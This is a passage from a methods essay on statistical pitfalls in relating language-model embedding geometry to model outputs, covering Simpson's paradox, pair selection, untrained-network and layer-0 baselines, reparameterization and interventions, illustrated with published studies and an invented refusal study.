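| Pairs | Adjusted attention, near | Adjusted attention, far | Share of far pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same paragraph | 0.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Across a boundary | −0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.7 |

The boundary lowers attention by 0.1 at both distances but appears to raise it by 0.2 overall. This is Simpson's paradox with distance as the category. The error goes in this direction only if adjusted attention rises with distance, even though raw attention falls. The straight line probably subtracted too much at long distances.

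Xiang's replacement, the exact-distance estimator, compares only pairs at the same distance. Let A(d, k) be the average adjusted attention between tokens that are d tokens and k paragraphs apart, and n(d, k) the number of such pairs. The estimated effect of being k paragraphs apart is

U(k) = Σ n(d, k) × [A(d, k) − A(d, 0)] / Σ n(d, k)

where both sums run over the distances d. The result is a weighted average of the differences at each distance, so it must be negative if all of them are. In the example, it is −0.1 whatever the weights. With this estimator, all three of Xiang's collections showed compression, with maximum depths of −0.77 for code, −0.48 for Wikipedia and −0.31 for web pages. Two other ways of weighting the distances changed these figures by no more than about 0.03.

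Exact matching leaves fewer pairs for each comparison. Xiang required at least 2,000 pairs for every combination of d and k, because sparse combinations in the code data sometimes showed dilation. With a minimum of 200 pairs, 32 combinations showed dilation, and with 2,000 none did. The choice of cutoff matters little here, because those 32 combinations had so few pairs that the estimate for code was −0.77 under either cutoff, but choosing a cutoff because it removes contrary results is normally a serious problem.

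The estimator also needs both kinds of pair at every distance. The longest paragraph in the Wikipedia data has 465 tokens, so no same-paragraph pair can be further apart than that. Beyond 1,024 tokens, distance and the number of paragraphs increase almost together in all three collections, and no statistical method can separate them reliably, so Xiang made no estimate there. The invented study would have the same problem if every intrusion prompt were longer than every everyday question, because there would be no pairs of equal length to compare.

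In Xiang's study, the relationship between embedding similarity and compression also changes sign with the level of analysis. Of the three collections, those whose neighbouring paragraphs had more similar embeddings showed deeper compression. Among 2,890 individual paragraphs, however, those with more similar neighbours showed shallower compression in every collection, after controls for length, vocabulary and position. The relationship across collections is weak evidence, because a random ordering of three collections would match it one time in six.

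### How the choice of pairs changes a correlation

A dataset with thousands of texts has millions of pairs, so analysts often use only some of them. Selecting pairs by embedding similarity changes the correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose embedding similarity and output similarity are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.30. Keeping only the most similar 10% and the least similar 10% of pairs raises the correlation to 0.49, because embedding similarity now varies more relative to the noise. Keeping only the most similar 10% lowers it to 0.13.

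Selecting pairs by a noisy measure can also create an apparent change. An analyst might pick the pairs with the highest similarity before fine-tuning a model and check how similar they are afterwards. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, pairs that began two standard deviations above average will end up only 1.6 above because of regression to the mean, even if fine-tuning had no systematic effect. Stoll, Infanti and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Post Hoc Analyses of Population Receptive Field Data* that binning causes the same problem when the same observations both define the bins and enter the comparison. An independent measurement, such as similarity computed from a different wording of each text, can define the bins instead.

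Analysts may also construct different kinds of pairs. Suppose some pairs are two wordings of one prompt, with an average cosine of 0.9 and an average difference in refusal rate of 0.05. The others are unrelated prompts, with an average cosine of 0.4 and an average refusal difference of 0.30. Within each kind, the cosine does not predict the refusal difference, and their standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.10, respectively.

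| Share of pairs that are rewordings | Correlation of cosine with refusal difference |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.17 |
| 10% | −0.57 |
| 50% | −0.77 |

The analyst decides how many rewordings to include and so decides how strong the correlation will be.

### Reversals and restatements

The way pairs were constructed misled Frias (2026) in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, which audits software that uses embeddings to check whether two texts mean the same thing. Such software treats a rewritten instruction as unchanged if its cosine similarity to the original exceeds a fixed threshold. One system approved a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", two instructions with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

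Frias edited each of 20 instructions in two ways. A reversal gave the opposite instruction, while a restatement kept the meaning but used new words. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did for all 20 instructions under all nine encoder configurations, or 180 of 180 cases. The restatements moved it 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. This appears to show that embeddings hardly reflect meaning.

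However, reversing an instruction often takes one word, whereas restating it replaces almost all of them. Word overlap, measured as the number of words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.715 between the originals and their reversals but only 0.062 between the originals and their restatements. The comparison had combined a change of meaning with the amount of editing:

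kind of edit → word overlap → cosine

Frias then used four variants of each instruction, combining the same or opposite meaning with high or low word overlap. With overlap matched, reversing the meaning moved the embedding *more* than preserving it in 29 of 36 comparisons (nine configurations, two tasks and two levels of overlap).

The effect on the evaluation was just as large. When Frias imitated the natural pattern by comparing high-overlap reversals with low-overlap restatements, the AUC for separating them was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning every reversal was closer to its original than any restatement was to its own. In the matched design, the AUC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. So some encoders can detect changes of meaning, but the one in the audited system performed at about chance.

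The count of 29 out of 36 is weaker evidence for the new order than it seems, because all the comparisons reuse the same 80 pairs and some configurations are variants of one encoder. The 180 cases likewise come from only 20 instructions. One language model generated the texts, and one person labelled them. Still, the change of direction is strong evidence that the original result depended on how much the edits changed the wording.

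Although researchers can use matched pairs to learn what the embeddings register, users still need the unmatched comparison to learn how the threshold will perform, because the software receives edits as people naturally write them. In a separate test, the audited system approved all 56 edits that changed the meaning and all 15 that preserved it.

### What to report

Analyses that report a correlation between averages should also report the slope and the text-level or pair-level correlation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports correlations for several geometric measures in synthetic data, both over all configurations and within each one. Intrinsic dimension correlated with how well a feature could be recovered when the configurations were combined, but not within them. Two other measures gave similar results both ways.

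Analysts should fix the bin widths before they see the outputs. With ten bins, the bin means of two unrelated variables will have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in seven, so someone who tries several widths has a good chance of finding a large correlation. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls it a form of circular analysis to divide data by a criterion chosen in retrospect.

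For pairs, the analyst should also count the independent texts in each bin and how often each one appears. Suppose one prompt in the invented study is written in Finnish and is less similar to every other prompt than any two of the others are to each other. If the analyst sorts the 19,900 pairs by similarity into bins of 100, the Finnish prompt's 199 pairs fill the lowest bin and 99 of the 100 places in the next. The Finnish prompt's refusal rate affects every pair in the lowest bin, so averaging can't cancel it out.

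Recomputing the correlation with narrower bins, bins matched on length, or random groups of the same size shows how much it depends on the choice of bins. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared how long people took over content-moderation dilemmas with how many tokens models used to reason about them, using random groups as a baseline. No random grouping gave as high a correlation as averaging by the features of the dilemmas, for any model or level of averaging. Since random groups preserve the original correlation on average, the gap indicates how much the chosen grouping raised it.

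### When an aggregate is the right target

Unlike averaging over many prompts, averaging several responses to one prompt keeps the prompt as the unit of analysis and removes only sampling noise. A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, so a single response is a noisy measurement of the prompt's refusal rate. In the invented study, suppose every prompt has its category's refusal rate and a geometric measure has a correlation of 0.50 with that rate. The expected correlation is only 0.28 with one response per prompt, but 0.47 with 20 responses, which is closer to the 0.50 the researcher wants to measure.

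An average over many texts is the right target when a decision concerns the whole group. For example, a company might use embeddings to sort incoming prompts into queues of 100 and need to know how many refusals to expect in each queue. The correlation of 0.71 applies to that task, as long as the company forms later queues in the same way. The correlation of 0.10 is the relevant one for deciding whether to send a single prompt to a human reviewer.

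## What shows that a correlation belongs to the model

A correlation that survives a length placebo, the category controls and a Mantel test may still have nothing to do with what the model learned. It could come from the number of dimensions, the words in the texts, or an architecture that would produce it without training. The tests below go roughly from weakest to strongest, starting with vectors unconnected to any model and ending with experiments that change a model's internal states.

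### Random vectors and made-up concepts

An analyst should expect two directions to be nearly orthogonal by default, because the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In Gemma-2B, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, the standard deviation is 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs lie within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that a language model represents hierarchies of concepts through right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" was perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The critics found the same right angles after replacing the animal categories with nonsense categories made of random objects, and again after replacing the model's word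 vectors with random ones.

Much of this comes from whitening, a linear transformation that Park and colleagues applied before measuring angles. Whitening gives the vectors equal variance in every direction, and if there are no more words than dimensions, it can make all the word vectors perpendicular. Take any three words with perpendicular vectors a, b and c of norm 1, and represent their "category" by the mean, m = (a + b + c)/3. Then

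m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

so the category is perpendicular to the step from the category to its member, whatever the three words mean. Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, which makes the result approximate.

The critics also objected that "joy" and "sadness" came out perpendicular instead of opposite. This is a weaker argument, because words for opposite emotions appear in similar sentences and need not have opposite vectors. The nonsense categories are a much stronger objection. They show that right angles are no evidence that Gemma has a hierarchy of animals, although it may still have one.

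An analyst can test a correlation between embeddings and model outputs by replacing each text's embedding with a random vector and repeating every later step, including centring, whitening and the choice of the best layer. Any correlation that still appears on average comes from the analysis. But the random vectors are unrelated to the texts, so this test can't detect an effect of length or vocabulary.

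### Untrained networks

A network with random weights gives a word the same starting vector wherever the word occurs, so texts that share words get similar embeddings. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on hidden states reached 94% accuracy with a trained model and 84% with a random one, so training the model added only ten points.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. High scores might suggest that the features are concepts learned by the model being studied.

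The researchers compared trained Pythia models with several altered versions. In one, they redrew all the weights at random but kept each weight matrix's mean and variance, and in another they redrew everything except the token vectors. They also tested the models' actual weights from before training. In the larger models, all these versions often scored about as well as the trained one. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the token vectors in a trained model with noise that changed each time a token appeared. Giving each token a consistent vector was therefore enough for a good score.

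One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few. *SAEBench* also found that the trained model did clearly better on most of its measures. An untrained baseline is informative because it doesn't rule out every finding.

To test a correlation between geometry and outputs, the analyst should take the embeddings from the untrained network but keep the outputs of the trained one, since an untrained model's responses are gibberish. Randomly redrawing the weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights is better than using the weights from before training, because training also changes the scale of the weights.

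### An input-layer control that could not fail

Layer 0 contains the token vectors before the model has processed them. Mean pooling these vectors gives an embedding that depends only on which tokens a text contains. If this embedding correlates with the outputs as strongly as a middle layer does, vocabulary alone is enough to produce a correlation that strong. With last-token readout, layer 0 can be useless as a baseline because it provides only the last token's vector, which can be the same for every text.

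*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied 14 small models using pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For each of 33 kinds of fact, Vicidomini subtracted the false sentence's last-token hidden state from the true sentence's, and found the direction along which these differences were largest. The cosines between the 33 directions formed a similar pattern in every model, and the average correlation between models was 0.80 after correction for measurement noise.

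To rule out that the pattern reflects only the words in the sentences, Vicidomini repeated the analysis at layer 0. All 528 cosines there were 1.0000, so Vicidomini concluded that the models' layers produce the pattern.

Every sentence ends in a full stop, so at layer 0 the last token's state is the same vector in all of them. The difference between any true sentence and any false one is therefore exactly zero and has no direction. The software presumably returned the same default direction 33 times, and no choice of facts could have changed the result. The control also does not address the objection, because layer 0 would look exactly the same if later layers merely copied information about the words to the full stop.

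A related check is whether layer 0 can distinguish true sentences from false ones. The full stop guarantees that it can't (an AUC of 0.5), though Vicidomini argues that the full stop makes the check meaningful. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer itself, so the check can fail. It did fail slightly, with an average AUC of 0.534 across six models.

A second control, at an early layer, could also have failed, because attention had already brought information from other words to the full stop. The correlation between models averaged only 0.03 there, which is some evidence against a word-based explanation. But the early pattern was barely reproducible even within a model, with correlations of −0.04 to 0.12 between samples of sentences, and patterns that noisy can't agree across models. Information about the words could also have reached the full stop between this layer and the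 much later ones used for the main result.

When Vicidomini removed the full stops, the new pattern still correlated with the original at 0.775. Vicidomini treats this as a sign of robustness, but it also fits the word-based explanation quite well. Without the full stop, the hidden state belongs to the answer word, so the two patterns would also agree if both reflected the answer words. A fairer control would compute the 33 directions from the layer-0 vectors of the answer words, such as "star" minus "planet", and compare their pattern with the one in later layers.

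### Word associations in eight models

Text-only baselines, which range from a token count to a separate encoder, use no information from the model under study. The word-association study by Schiekiera and colleagues includes two of them and is one of the better positive cases. Hidden states have an average correlation of 0.43 with the model's forced choices, compared with 0.20 for FastText, a set of word vectors learned from web text, and 0.11 for BERT, an older language model. A model's choices therefore match its geometry better than generic word similarity does.

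The design excludes several confounds. Most of the analyses put single nouns into fixed prompts, so length hardly varies. Word frequency doesn't account for the result either, because the correlation was 0.37 among rare nouns, 0.44 among medium-frequency nouns and 0.47 among common ones. Forced choice also matched the hidden states better than free association within 20 of 21 semantic categories, by about 0.13 for plants, animals and food and 0.30 for abstract categories. The correlation for forced choice was therefore positive in those 20 categories, unless the one for free association was negative.

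The test on held-out words also handles the problem of pairs that share a word. The small gain from adding behaviour was very uneven, reaching 0.159 of the variance for Gemma 2 when the researchers averaged each noun's states over 50 sentences. (The paper gives an average gain of 0.022 for forced choice alone but only 0.018 for the full model, which also includes free association.)

Some alternative explanations remain. Rare nouns split into more tokens, and the frequency bands control for this only roughly. Schiekiera and colleagues didn't compare their results with an untrained network. They left out layer 0 because it mainly reflects word identity, which is sensible for the main analysis, but layer 0 would be a useful baseline for the same reason. They also didn't hold out whole categories, such as all the animals, so the regression may work less well on new kinds of word.

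Hidden states taken from the forced-choice prompt matched the choices better than states averaged over sentences did (0.46 compared with 0.35), but they also matched FastText better (0.21 compared with 0.15) and other models' geometry better (about 0.80 compared with 0.57). The averaged states may just be noisier, which would weaken all three matches, so the closer match with the choices doesn't show that the state during the task drove them.

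### Geometry that changes while the model stays the same

Even a correlation that requires training can depend on arbitrary coordinates. If a network multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W, then for any invertible matrix D

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

so the analyst can transform the state and undo the transformation in the weights. The outputs stay the same, but the geometry may not. In the first worked example, A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (−4, 3), and their cosines correlated with the similarity of refusal rates at 0.93. Tripling the first coordinate changes the cosine between A and C from 0 to −0.79 and raises the correlation to 0.98. Tripling the second coordinate instead lowers the correlation to 0.86.

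Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such transformations to two small image classifiers. Their predictions stayed the same, but the cosines changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. About 16% of each image's ten nearest neighbours also changed. Cain reports this as about 28%, which is one minus the overlap score of 0.72. But that score divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, so 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten stayed the same.

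The objection is weaker for language models. Most of them divide each hidden state by its size before using it. Stretching one coordinate changes that size by a different factor for each text, so the next weights can't undo the effect. They can undo a rotation, but rotations don't change cosines, distances or norms. The objection is stronger for states taken just after the division. The model usually multiplies each of their coordinates by a learned weight, and rescaling that weight while compensating in the next matrix changes the cosines without affecting the outputs.

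Some measures change even under rotation. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested parallel analysis, which counts the principal components in a set of hidden states. It counts a component only if its variance exceeds what appears after shuffling each coordinate's values separately. Suppose all the variation lies along the first coordinate, with variance 2. Shuffling leaves this variance at 2, so the method counts no components. After a 45-degree rotation, two coordinates each have variance 1 and are perfectly correlated. The largest component still has variance 2, but shuffling breaks the correlation and reduces it to about 1, so the method now counts one.

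Karasan rotated the hidden states of five language models without changing their outputs. In the median comparison, the number of components counted changed for 79% of the documents. A score based on these components was meant to show whether a document contained the evidence for an answer, and its verdict changed for 26%. Repeating the shuffles without rotating the states changed none of 1,200 verdicts. The count typically changed by only 2 out of about 39, but a threshold can turn such small changes into different verdicts. Two alternative scores based on dot products between states changed by less than one part in ten million.

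A transformation may change a measure only slightly. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026), rescaling each hidden unit of a small network by a factor between 0.5 and 2 changed one measure, the tortuosity of the path its representations took during training, by 2.4% on average.

A measure that no invertible transformation can change is useless for most text datasets. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, some invertible matrix can turn almost any set of 200 embeddings into any other, so such a measure would give nearly every dataset the same value. Whitening the 200 embeddings after centring them has the same problem, because every cosine becomes −1/199 and there is no variation left to correlate. Cain recommends CKA as more stable, but uneven stretching can change it too, as *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves for linear CKA.

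Trying several measures also helps define the claim. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* reports that distances between prompts generally grow from layer to layer, even for prompts made of random tokens, mainly because the norms grow. Differences between topics appeared only with centred cosine.

Measures may agree because they share a cause, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* compared 108 models trained under controlled variations. Its geometric measures largely agreed with one another, but none reliably predicted performance. Training settings such as batch size and weight decay strongly influenced both effective rank and performance, so differences in these settings could confound a comparison between models.

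### Moving a word and measuring the side effects

Researchers can intervene by changing the geometry and checking whether the model's outputs change with it. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) defined 28 directions in the input embeddings of Gemma 3 models, such as ugly–beautiful and cruel–kind. Each direction was the difference between the vectors of two antonyms, averaged over ten pairs. They then moved a word's vector along one direction and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. For example, they moved "winter" toward "beautiful" and checked whether the model became more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel".

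Moving a vector by 35% of its norm along one direction moves it along a second direction by 35% of its norm times the cosine between the two. If the model's answers depend on a word's position along each direction, moving the word along the first should also change the answers tied to the second, in proportion to the cosine. Kozlowski and colleagues found a clear linear relationship between these side effects and the cosine in models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of directions. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

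This design rules out many more confounds than the word-association study does. The researchers compared each word with itself in the same prompt, so length, topic and word frequency can't explain why the answers changed. Pairs of directions with a cosine near zero also serve as a baseline for the effect of disturbing the vector at all.

But the researchers set only the movement of the word, not the cosines between directions, so the relationship between cosine and side effect is still a correlation over pairs. The 28 directions form 378 pairs, each sharing a direction with 52 others. Kozlowski and colleagues report p-values below 0.001. If the pairs amounted to only 27 independent observations, the minimum from the earlier formula, the correlation would have to exceed 0.60 to give such a p-value. Shuffling whole directions would give a more trustworthy p-value.

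Scales that express approval, such as good–bad and kind–cruel, tend to align with one another, and the model's answers on them may also be easier to shift. A regression with an effect for each direction would separate this from the effect of the cosine. The antonyms that define a direction also serve as the answer options, so a model that favours whichever option has a vector closer to the altered word would produce the same pattern without any broader concept of kindness. Using five of the antonym pairs to define each direction and the other five as answer options would test this.

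Vicidomini's study tests this kind of intervention against a useful control, removing a random direction. Removing the part of certain layers' contribution that lay along the truth direction made true and false sentences easier to separate in 17 of 18 tests, raising AUC by 0.014 on average. The control had almost no effect. However, the study measured the separation of hidden states, not the model's answers, so the result doesn't link geometry to outputs.

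### When a control removes too much

Adding controls does not always make a result more credible. A study over-controls when it adjusts for a variable that is part of the effect or a consequence of it. Response length was one example of a mediator. In a study of middle-layer geometry, a later layer's hidden state is another, because the middle layer affects the output through it.

Schiekiera and colleagues used the geometry of other models as a baseline, which raises a related problem. Suppose other models' geometry relates to a model's choices only because it resembles the model's own geometry. The reported average correlations are 0.74 between the model's own geometry and that of other models, and 0.43 between its own geometry and its choices. Other models' geometry would then have a correlation of 0.32 with the choices. Controlling for it would reduce the correlation between the model's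 own geometry and its choices from 0.43 to 0.31, even though the whole effect was genuine. The standardized slope for the model's own geometry in a regression on both would stay at 0.43, which is a good reason to report it as well.

The baseline is still useful for testing whether behaviour reveals something specific to one model. If all language models represent "dog" and "cat" as similar and therefore choose them together, the correlation comes from what each model learned but isn't unique to any of them.

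Adjusting for a variable that geometry and output both influence can create a correlation or erase one. For example, a monitoring system might compute a risk score from a prompt's hidden state and whether the model refused. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.6 with both the geometric measure and refusal. If those two are uncorrelated, controlling for the score gives them a partial correlation of −0.56. If they have a genuine correlation of 0.36, controlling for the score reduces it to zero.

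Whitening can also remove too much. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the correlation between words' positions and human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that scales such as kind–cruel and good–bad overlap in people's minds too, so removing the overlap loses real information. That is plausible, but whitening also magnifies low-variance directions, which may be mostly noise, and this could explain some of the drop.

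The safest controls are properties of the text fixed before the model processes it, such as token count, language or a topic label assigned by a person. A variable computed from the model's states or responses needs a causal diagram before it is used as a control.

### The checks applied to the invented study

The invented study claims that prompts close together in embedding space receive similar responses because of how the model organises requests. The table lists the checks in order. If a result "ends the claim", the correlation no longer supports the claim, but the claim may still be true.

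| Check | Ends the claim | Narrows the claim | Lets it stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, categories and pairs | No correlation remains within categories at similar lengths | It remains only among everyday questions | It remains in most categories when whole prompts are shuffled or resampled |
| Random vectors | They give as strong a correlation | They give a weaker one, and fixing the analysis reduces the original | Their correlations average zero |
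| Untrained network | It does as well as the trained model | It does less well, so only the excess depends on training | It gives almost no correlation |
| Mean-pooled layer 0 | It does as well as the middle layer | It does as well in some categories | The middle layer does clearly better in all of them |
| Text-only baselines | Embeddings add nothing to token count, vocabulary and a separate encoder | They add something in some categories | They improve predictions in every category |
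| New prompts and categories | The relationship fails on new prompts of the same kinds | It holds for these but fails for a new category, such as legal advice | It holds for both |
| Other geometric measures | The result changes under rotations that preserve the outputs | It holds for cosine but not distance, so it concerns direction only | It is similar for several measures |
| Intervention | Moving states towards often-refused prompts has no more effect than random moves | Only one direction affects refusal | Refusals change as the geometry predicts, whichever prompts the states move towards |

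The first row is a serious obstacle here because there may be no intrusion prompts and everyday questions of equal length to compare. The researchers would first need to write short intrusion prompts and long everyday questions. An untrained network would probably also produce a substantial correlation, since the categories differ in vocabulary as well as length.

A correlation may fail the text-only check because the model responds to the meaning of the prompts, which an encoder can also capture. The encoder may then predict refusals as well as the model's own states do. In that case, the correlation provides no evidence about how the model organises requests, but an intervention still could.

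To intervene, the researchers could take the difference between the average embeddings of intrusion prompts and everyday questions of the same length, and add half of it to every token state of an everyday question at the chosen layer. This moves the mean-pooled embedding by the same amount. Before running the test, they should use the original data to predict the new refusal rate, say 40% instead of 5%. They should also try random vectors of the same norm and check that the responses are still coherent, because a damaged model may stop answering for reasons unrelated to refusal. If the refusal rate doesn't change, they need to check that the shift persists in later layers, because a shift that later layers cancel can't show whether the geometry matters.
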